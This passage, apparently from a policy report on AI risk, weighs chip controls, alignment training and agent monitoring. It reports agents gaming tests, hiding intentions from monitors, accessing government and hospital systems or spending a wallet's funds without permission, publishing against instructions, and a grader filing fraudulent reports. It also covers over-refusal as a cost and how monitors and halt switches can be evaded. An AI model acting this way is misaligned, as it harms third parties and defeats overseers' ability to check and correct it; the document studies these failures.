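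The two sides are closer on chips than these arguments suggest. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls "a modest intervention" and accept that reasonable people can disagree about them. They still object that the controls don't achieve much. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, and that models almost anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. The Institute for Progress agrees that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, since training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year, and it also recommends heavy spending on resilience.

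Both sides therefore expect chip controls to delay the spread of dangerous AI without preventing it, but they disagree about how much the delay matters. The institute takes seriously the possibility that big jumps in capability will come every week or even every day once AI automates AI research, which would make eight months a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden take-off, so they value a few months mainly as time to prepare defences.

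The weakest part of the institute's case is its assumption that American companies would use a longer lead over China to work on safety. The institute reports that leading AI companies already use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. These companies are competing with one another as well as with China, and chip controls on China don't slow their American rivals. The government could require companies to use the extra time for safety, but the institute doesn't recommend imposing such a rule now. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a weakness, because resilience may not help much against a system that outwits every defender at once.

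A person's view of chip controls depends on more than how dangerous they think AI is. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner largely accepts that rapid progress could give many people the means of mass killing, but prefers investing in resilience to a strict nonproliferation regime, which Toner thinks would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

Chip controls don't pass the strict test. In the ordinary-harm scenario, American and allied firms lose some sales, and the controls cause friction with allied governments. The institute replies that chips are so scarce that each one sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. That may be true of chips, but it doesn't address lost equipment sales. In the loss-of-control scenario, the controls help if the leading companies use the extra time well, but do harm if China cuts corners on safety to catch up or refuses to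 join the talks on managing AI risk that the institute also recommends.

The result also depends on whose benefits count. An American official may treat China's loss of computing power as a gain, but someone adding up the effects on the whole world would not. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* lists robust policy options for Europe, including increasing Europe's leverage over semiconductors and building a high-security data centre under European control. That leverage would come partly from other countries' dependence on Europe, so a measure can be robust for the country that adopts it and still leave others worse off.

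### Why agreement is weaker than robustness

If two camps with opposite views both support a measure, that is some evidence in its favour. But they may share a mistaken belief, and a robust measure has to work in futures that neither expects.

The Asterisk essay shows how quickly a shared belief can fail. Its authors all thought "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. They define the term as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently.

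That forecast proved wrong for mathematics in less than a year. AI solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, and Fist and colleagues observed that by August it was regularly making impressive breakthroughs. They also describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development, where its capabilities double every seven months, and of cybersecurity, where they double every five.

Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory results, so the forecast could hold up longer in biology or medicine. But AI has made progress in research that involves experiments. The Institute for Progress describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The experiments ran on computers, which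 made them much faster than most laboratory work.

Other forecasts in the essay have done better or are still open. The authors thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and by late 2026 it had largely solved many of them. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. The agreement about strong AGI was weak from the start. The *AI 2027* authors joined it "only barely", with median forecasts between 2030 and 2035, and the AI Futures Project has since brought forward its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

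These surprises affect some policies on the list more than others. Government expertise and transparency become more valuable if AI improves faster than expected, because officials have less time to find out what is happening. The essay's case for spreading AI through the economy is weakened, because it rests on the expectation that, until strong AGI arrives, AI will mostly remain a tool that can't work alone for long, and that industries will hand over tasks gradually as it proves reliable. A business that adopts agents able to work unsupervised for days is taking a different risk from the one the essay considered.

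Support for a measure also doesn't show how much to spend on it. Both camps want alignment research, but Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one safeguard among several, while the *AI 2027* authors consider it extremely important for strong AGI because they expect the other safeguards to fail as systems become superhuman. A foundation with $10 million to divide between alignment and other forms of control could learn from both camps that each option is worthwhile, but not how to split the money.

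Vague wording makes agreement even easier. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: an arrangement in which humans live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build that arrangement. Hardly anyone would object to either, but supporters and opponents of chip controls could each claim that their policy is the way to achieve them.

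The people who would pay for these measures are also largely missing from the discussion. Researchers and policy specialists wrote all four lists, and a taxpayer or a small software company might value the same measures differently. Before funding a measure, a donor could ask its supporters to name the future in which it would do worst and estimate the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor have named such a future for competition and open models, but none of the lists includes one for every entry.

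## Training models to behave reliably

Both camps want more alignment research, but the term covers work ranging from making chatbots more truthful to looking for hidden goals in systems that don't exist yet. Behaviour training brings the quickest benefits. It mainly aims to make models follow people's intentions, admit when they don't know something, resist flattering the user and complete tasks without gaming the test, all of which matter to customers today. It is less clear whether this training would work on a system that people could no longer check.

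### Learning from human preferences

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which makes them fluent but not helpful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. It is hard to write down rules for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train the model, in three steps:

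1. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

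P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores two points higher than its rival should therefore win about 88% of the time. The last step then maximises:

average reward − β × D

D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this step, and β sets how heavily training penalises that drift. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, the model would eventually find answers that score well but that people dislike.

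Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied these steps to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples and rank answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the newly trained model's answers about 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, the newly trained model's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing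 more in alignment was then more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

That result is now dated, and RLHF has become one training stage among several. Lambert says developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a piece of code. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a large scale to teach its R1 model to reason. Some developers now train several specialist models and then combine their skills in one. An AI judge can mark open-ended work against a list of criteria, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). These later stages use far more computing power than RLHF did in 2022, so the 2% figure doesn't show how much behaviour training uses today.

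Training models to do what people intend matters for catastrophic risk because a system that does so won't be working against them. But RLHF trains a model to produce answers that raters like, which may not be what anyone intended. Obedience is also a problem when the instructions are harmful. The 2022 InstructGPT models usually followed such instructions, and when Ouyang and colleagues told them to be as biased as possible, they wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

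### Admitting ignorance

Models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a student facing a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would score better than "I don't know" on average only if the model was more than 75% sure.

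Many tests that companies use to advertise their models still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent ones that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so preference training can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of existing tests instead of adding new hallucination tests, because companies train their models to do well on the tests that dominate the rankings.

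In the near term, people benefit from knowing when to check an answer, which would have helped the lawyers who filed invented cases. But a model may become too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model sometimes hedged on simple questions, probably because they had told raters to reward humility. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model hallucinated and flattered much less than its predecessor, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A company that makes this change first may also fall in the rankings while its rivals' models keep guessing.

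Training models to admit what they don't know is less useful against catastrophic risk. It would help people overseeing a powerful system tell how sure it was of its answers, but the system could still lie about its plans.

### Resisting flattery

Customers enjoy flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, so a fix for it is harder to sell. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering models' answers as better than those of more candid models, trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again.

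Training can easily make a model sycophantic, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model praised users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It thinks this and other changes, which had each looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific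 test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this "the wrong call" and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

A less flattering model gives users better advice, but the company may lose some of their loyalty. Outside money or regulation could therefore achieve more here than with hallucination, which customers already want reduced. Flattery also matters for catastrophic risk because a flattering model has learned to please whoever is judging it. If an engineer asks such a model to review a safety plan, it may praise the plan even if the plan is flawed.

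### Completing tasks without gaming the test

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting how people or programs grade its work, as the boat-racing agent did. This is a commercial problem because a customer who pays for working software may get software that only passes the tests.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team studied the problem in coding agents, which earn a reward when their repairs pass tests. In one set of training runs, attempts in which the agent found an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so ordinary training would have encouraged this behaviour. The team built a monitor that recorded everything the agent did and cut the reward for suspicious behaviour. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list of suspicious behaviours.

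| Average over three coding benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed honestly | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed by cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The honest pass rate rose by 20 points while the total pass rate fell by almost eight. A company that looked only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made its product worse. However, the Qwen Team counted a pass as honest if the monitor didn't flag it, and training had penalised only what the monitor could detect. Any cheating the monitor missed would count as honest, so the true rate of cheating could be higher than 0.6%.

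Developers can also make cheating harder without retraining the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on office and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. Protecting the grading system and checking each step cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. These protections mainly take engineers' time.

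Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of cases and the other in 0.6%. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison only suggests that the methods that have extended RLHF can make reward hacking worse.

Of the four aims, this one is most closely linked to loss of control. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded, and Christiano's warning about a takeover is about models that learn to game their scores.

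### How consistent today's models are

A model that usually works is enough for a person who checks every answer, but not for a company that wants to leave it unsupervised. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how far the best models are from being reliable enough for unsupervised use. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

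The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a group of four questions, with four tries per question. The five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have been right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but the actual figure was 92.4%. It mostly failed the same questions every time, so asking again would rarely have helped. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

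The 86% doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The human volunteers got 90.8% of the lead questions right without calculators or other aids, but they didn't have to answer 16 times. The 86% also doesn't mainly measure alignment, because about 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, which show a lack of ability rather than a failure to pursue what the user wants. In about 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar riddle instead of the altered one it was given, which is closer to an alignment failure.

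Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on longer tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the team also reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is:

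(2p − 1)²

Four successes in five attempts give a score of just 0.36. Five successes give a score of 1, but so do five failures, because the score measures only how predictable the results are.

Over those two years, the agents became much more accurate, but their reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. They coped well with technical faults but could still fail when someone reworded a request. Recent models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules. The result fits the slow adoption expected by Kapoor and Narayanan, who was also a co-author of this study.

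The newest models may be improving faster. On Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. However, the measure uses short, easy questions, and a long task gives an agent many more chances to go wrong.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system aligned. It is negative when alignment improves the product. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the part that affects reasoning. If J₀ is a model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J₁ is its score afterwards, then:

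tax = J₀ − J₁

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension and at translating French, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original next-word training back in. They warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high tax, which would leave the most capable systems unaligned.

Later measurements point in both directions.

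| Case | Effect on safety | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training for reasoning models, 2025 | Fewer harmful answers | Lower reasoning accuracy |
| Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | None, since the tasks were harmless | 4.4 points lower on the strict consistency measure |
| Protected grading, 2026 | Cheating down from 6.5% to 0.8% | No significant change |
| Monitoring of coding agents, 2026 | Passes by cheating down from 28.6% to 0.6% | Honest passes up by 20 points |

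*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had become less safe while learning to reason. Further training on safety examples restored their safety but made them worse at reasoning, and the more effective of the two sets of examples harmed reasoning more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that better methods make this loss small but don't eliminate it. *SAVeR²* proposes to avoid it by using moderately difficult examples and rewards that a program can check.

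Training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to carry a positive tax because the model has to distinguish them from similar harmless ones. In Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 became much better at refusing malicious hacking requests, but it also turned down more legitimate ones. The tax isn't always large, and Anthropic found very little needless refusal in Claude Fable 5 when it tested areas such as user wellbeing and bias. Training against reward hacking can have a negative tax because customers already want honest work.

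### Would it work on systems people cannot check?

The example in the section on regret gave reliability training a value of 30 in both the loss-of-control and ordinary-harm scenarios. Its real value in the loss-of-control scenario could be far higher or below zero, depending on whether good behaviour carries over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't.

There is some evidence that training carries over to new subjects. The 2022 models learned to follow instructions about code and in other languages, although very few of their training examples covered either. More recently, OpenAI trained a model in good behaviour using only conversations about health, and reported that it also did better on unrelated tests of deception and reward hacking. In its posts, as republished by the website Sulat, the company calls this "an early step" and gives no figures.

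Practical experience may also carry over to more capable systems. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on real products shows researchers which methods fail, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems include RLHF. As its title suggests, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives some hope that training can tolerate a grader that makes mistakes. If so, people could supervise a system without judging every answer correctly. But a consistent blind spot is more dangerous than random mistakes, because a capable model can learn to exploit it.

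One argument against transfer is that graders may not keep up with more capable models. The Qwen Team argues that checking a coding agent's work has already become harder than producing it, and that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve. Its monitor kept working because the reviewer kept finding new forms of cheating. If a system cheated in ways that no reviewer could recognise, training would reward the cheating.

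Good behaviour on easy tasks is also a poor guide to behaviour on hard ones. When Thaman made the honest route longer but left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models cheated more often. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across all the models is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that how much a model cheated in one setting didn't predict what it would do in another.

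Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is remarkably good at recognising tests, which raises the worry that it behaves well only to pass them. OpenAI acknowledged in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can be consistent and know its own limits while pursuing goals its users don't share.

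There is fairly good reason to expect trained behaviour to carry over to new tasks when they are about as hard as the old ones and people can still grade the results. For systems whose work people can't check, both those who expect this and those who doubt it are extrapolating from weaker models. Rebuilding the grader as models improve seems more likely to keep working than any particular reward, but only if a person or trustworthy tool can recognise cheating afterwards.

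### Value in the three scenarios

The table gives the likely sign of the net benefit to society, and whether it rests on measurement or argument.

| Work | Ordinary harm | Severe accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following intentions | Positive (measurement) | Probably positive, though obedient models also help criminals (argument) | Positive if it transfers (argument) |
| Admitting ignorance | Positive (measurement) | Positive, because operators know when to step in (argument) | Small (argument) |
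| Resisting flattery | Positive (measurement of the harm, argument about the cure) | Small but positive (argument) | Small but positive (argument) |
| Completing tasks honestly | Positive (measurement) | Positive, given the Hugging Face break-in (argument) | Large if it transfers; negative if models learn to hide their cheating (argument) |

Even the measured entries rest partly on argument, because the studies measure errors and preferences, not money. Ouyang and colleagues came closest to comparing costs with benefits, but their cost figures are out of date. It is still reasonable to expect a positive return in the ordinary-harm scenario, since companies already pay for much of this work to improve their products. The table leaves out one possible drawback, which is that better behaviour may also make models more capable and speed up AI development.

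The benefits of training against reward hacking are the best measured in the ordinary-harm scenario and the most uncertain in the loss-of-control scenario. If the training teaches a model to cheat only where nobody is looking, the model will seem safer than it is and people will trust it with more. A funder can reduce that danger by paying for tests that are harder than the training tasks and use checks absent from training.

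## Monitoring, incident reporting and security

Training can fail without anyone noticing, so companies also pay for safeguards that limit the damage when an AI system misbehaves. Most of these work the same way whether the cause is a careless instruction, a criminal or a hidden goal. People record what an agent does, detect trouble, stop it, tell those affected and fix the cause. A failure in an early step can waste the money spent on later ones, because people cannot stop misbehavior they have not detected.

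### What went wrong in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the agent raised the question of ethics and then described the money as "effectively abandoned". The payment went through on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

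The Australian government learned of a breach of its Medicare system 84 days after it happened. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for health statistics on 18 June, and the company notified the government on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side has found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

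The direct damage therefore seems small, but for 84 days OpenAI did not warn the portal's operators to look for the weakness or check their files. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Officials in Canberra were also slow, as shown by emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In October, Anthropic published a similar review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that was restricted or cost money, and evaded limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

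These are the companies' own accounts and cover only what the companies found. They are good evidence that agents already need supervision, but weaker evidence that an expensive monitoring system would pay for itself in the ordinary-harm scenario, because the known damage was small.

### Recording and detecting

Transcripts, the records of an agent's work, let investigators find problems long after they happened. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff collecting records for METR found a fourth case, dating from January.

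Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Reviewing the 9.2 million at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so a company that keeps records on this scale also has to pay for AI reviewers.

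Storing transcripts probably costs little compared with running the models, and Anthropic couldn't have searched without them. Transcripts are less useful if an agent can edit them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that OpenAI's training rules of September 2026 require tamper-proof storage.

Detecting trouble while it is happening costs much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the agent's reasoning, its actions and their order. The order matters because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. By late October, the system had four automated layers before a case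 reached a person, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely by type of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, and it doesn't pass the cost on to customers. If it monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, the overall increase would be about 10%.

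Suppose a company spends $50 million a year running agents. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring them all would cost $10 million. Monitoring that prevented half of the damage would pay for itself only if the agents would otherwise cause more than $20 million of damage a year. Agents that handle payments or customers' files could easily cause that much. If AI poses only ordinary risks, it is harder to believe that every research job would cause enough damage to justify monitoring, so the company might monitor only the agents with dangerous permissions.

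False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. OpenAI deliberately made its first monitor for long-running agents cautious, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Mengesha points out that repeated false alarms make people distrust a warning system and press for looser standards. Missed cases are harder to count. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet measure confidently how much misbehaviour its monitors miss in everyday work, so the "half" in the example above is a guess.

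Transcripts can also contain confidential documents and private messages. OpenAI shows its staff only the interactions that automated review flags as possible problems, which protects privacy and saves staff time. It also means that people rarely see the interactions that automated review does not flag.

### When a system hides what it does

Monitoring depends heavily on models writing down their reasoning openly. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers used one language model to read another's reasoning and caught the second model exploiting loopholes. When they penalised the "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intentions. A company that trains a model to satisfy its monitor can therefore leave the monitor unable to detect misbehaviour.

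The AI reviewers can also fail. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently treat the agent's behaviour as a problem. Forlini recounts that on 6 October another of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings from an evaluation. If the agent and its reviewer are similar models, they may share faults.

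In the loss-of-control scenario, monitoring could be extremely valuable while a dangerous system is still bad at hiding what it does, but almost worthless once the system can deceive every reviewer. It could even do harm if people gave the system more power because of a clean report. Detectors that monitor internal activity instead of written reasoning may stay useful for longer, but nobody has tested them on a system that capable.

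### Stopping an agent

OpenAI has built a central halt system for its research computers. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room*. It is one of the safeguards, along with training without internet access, that OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI"控制室"* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how Control Room stops a job. A person or the monitoring system marks the job as stopped. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This protects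 against sabotage, but a simple fault could also halt research.

Halting a job is the quickest part of the process. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Including the 35 seconds for the halt, a job could run for about an hour after the monitors flagged it, although the monitors can also pause a job directly. Most of the 19 published cases took months to come to light, so earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster halt.

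Refusing further output also can't undo what an agent has already done. A program it started on another computer could keep running, as could a copy of the model outside the company. In the loss-of-control scenario, the switch might therefore stop the agent only if someone used it within the first hour.

Using the switch can slow a developer's own work. OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model for further testing in 2026, and an employee who posts as roon noted that it had done so "at expense to internal acceleration" (reprinted in the newsletter thezvi).

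### Reporting and fixing

An incident report mostly helps people outside the company that files it. The owner of a website can repair the weakness it describes, and other developers can check their own agents for the same behaviour. The company gives up staff time and risks embarrassment or a lawsuit. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in this kind of safeguard because a few organisations bear the burden while many share the benefits.

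Voluntary reporting has improved. OpenAI set up its public list after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it gave staff a new process for raising safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). But a company that reports voluntarily also decides what counts as an incident and when to disclose it.

Mengesha looks for better rules in older fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to pass on warnings of disease within a fixed time, even if the facts are uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that officials needn't argue about terms during an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify, since psychological harm to users may build up gradually and a cyberattack can turn into a biosafety problem. A legal reporting deadline would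 achieve little if it began only when a company discovered the incident, because the company might not discover it for three months.

Incident reports can also help attackers. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing the organisations' weaknesses. One solution would be to tell the victim and a regulator immediately and publish the details after the weaknesses are fixed.

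Fixing the cause is slow, but a good fix reduces the work in every later step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told it to post some research results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model published them on GitHub, and outsiders used the method before the company could withdraw it. After this and other failures, OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that could pause a session.

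OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. An outside reviewer might have rated one of the missed actions as more severe. The model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and only a timeout prevented damage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a visible failure but may leave the underlying tendency in place. Some of the companies' work addresses underlying causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of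 a narrow task. OpenAI's September rules require researchers to investigate serious cases by changing or repeating parts of the training, and require the company to publish the findings. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is right that automated graders had been rewarding cheating they failed to detect, the lasting solution is to fix the graders.

### How a careful latecomer could win

Jackson argues in the RAND paper on AI competition that safeguards, which usually appear in a budget as a cost, can also be a competitive advantage. In Jackson's view, the benefits of AI would arrive over many years, as would the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption, so the eventual winner is whoever accumulates the most benefit after subtracting that damage. Governments tend instead to treat AI as a sprint won by the first to build an advanced system.

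The argument builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Small failures in a complex system can combine in ways no designer foresaw, and if the system's parts are tightly connected, the failures spread before anyone understands them. In such systems, some accidents are inevitable, however good the precautions. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse because they act fast inside systems that are already complex. Jackson also describes four futures between extreme abundance and extinction, all of which assume that AI brings large benefits.

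| Future | AI incidents | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small, and confined to the firm that caused them | Large net benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger, with some spreading | Small net benefit |
| 3 | Frequent major disruption that spreads between firms and countries | Small net cost |
| 4 | Close to catastrophic, with firms suffering repeatedly from other firms' incidents | Large net cost |

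Incidents so far look most like the first future, where good risk management gives only a slight edge. In the third future, risk management could decide which firms and countries win, and in the fourth, which ones survive. Even firms and countries that avoid AI would need protection from other people's accidents. Latecomers can also learn from the leader's mistakes and avoid the enormous cost of getting there first.

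One of Jackson's charts compares the leader with a runner-up that adopts AI later but has 5% lower accident costs. The chart has no numbers, but a short formula reproduces it. Let b be the yearly benefit, c the leader's yearly cost and T the runner-up's delay. After t years, the totals are:

Leader: (b − c)t

Runner-up: (b − 0.95c)(t − T)

The runner-up draws level when:

t = T(b − 0.95c) / 0.05c

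Suppose the benefit is 100 a year, the leader's cost is 90 a year, and the runner-up starts five years later with costs 5% lower. The leader gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so the runner-up's total gain catches up about 16 years after the leader starts. The 5% saving raises the yearly gain by 45% because the gain is a small difference between two large numbers. The result changes a lot if costs are different.

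| Leader's yearly cost | Leader's yearly gain | Runner-up's yearly gain | When the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 105 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| 110 | −10 | −4.5 | Ahead from the start, but losing money |

The latecomer therefore wins only if accidents consume nearly all of the benefits. If accidents cost a tenth of the benefits, a 5% advantage is practically worthless. Once costs exceed benefits by more than about 5.3%, the latecomer loses money too and would do better not to adopt AI.

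Jackson states that the chart holds costs constant for simplicity, but a leader that is losing money to accidents has a strong reason to reduce them. If it matched the 5% saving before the runner-up caught up, it would stay ahead permanently. The formula also leaves out the cost of better risk management. In the example with costs of 90, the saving is 4.5 a year, so a safety programme costing more than that would wipe it out. Investors also prefer early profits. If they discount future gains by more than about 7.7% a year, the runner-up's total never overtakes the leader's in present value.

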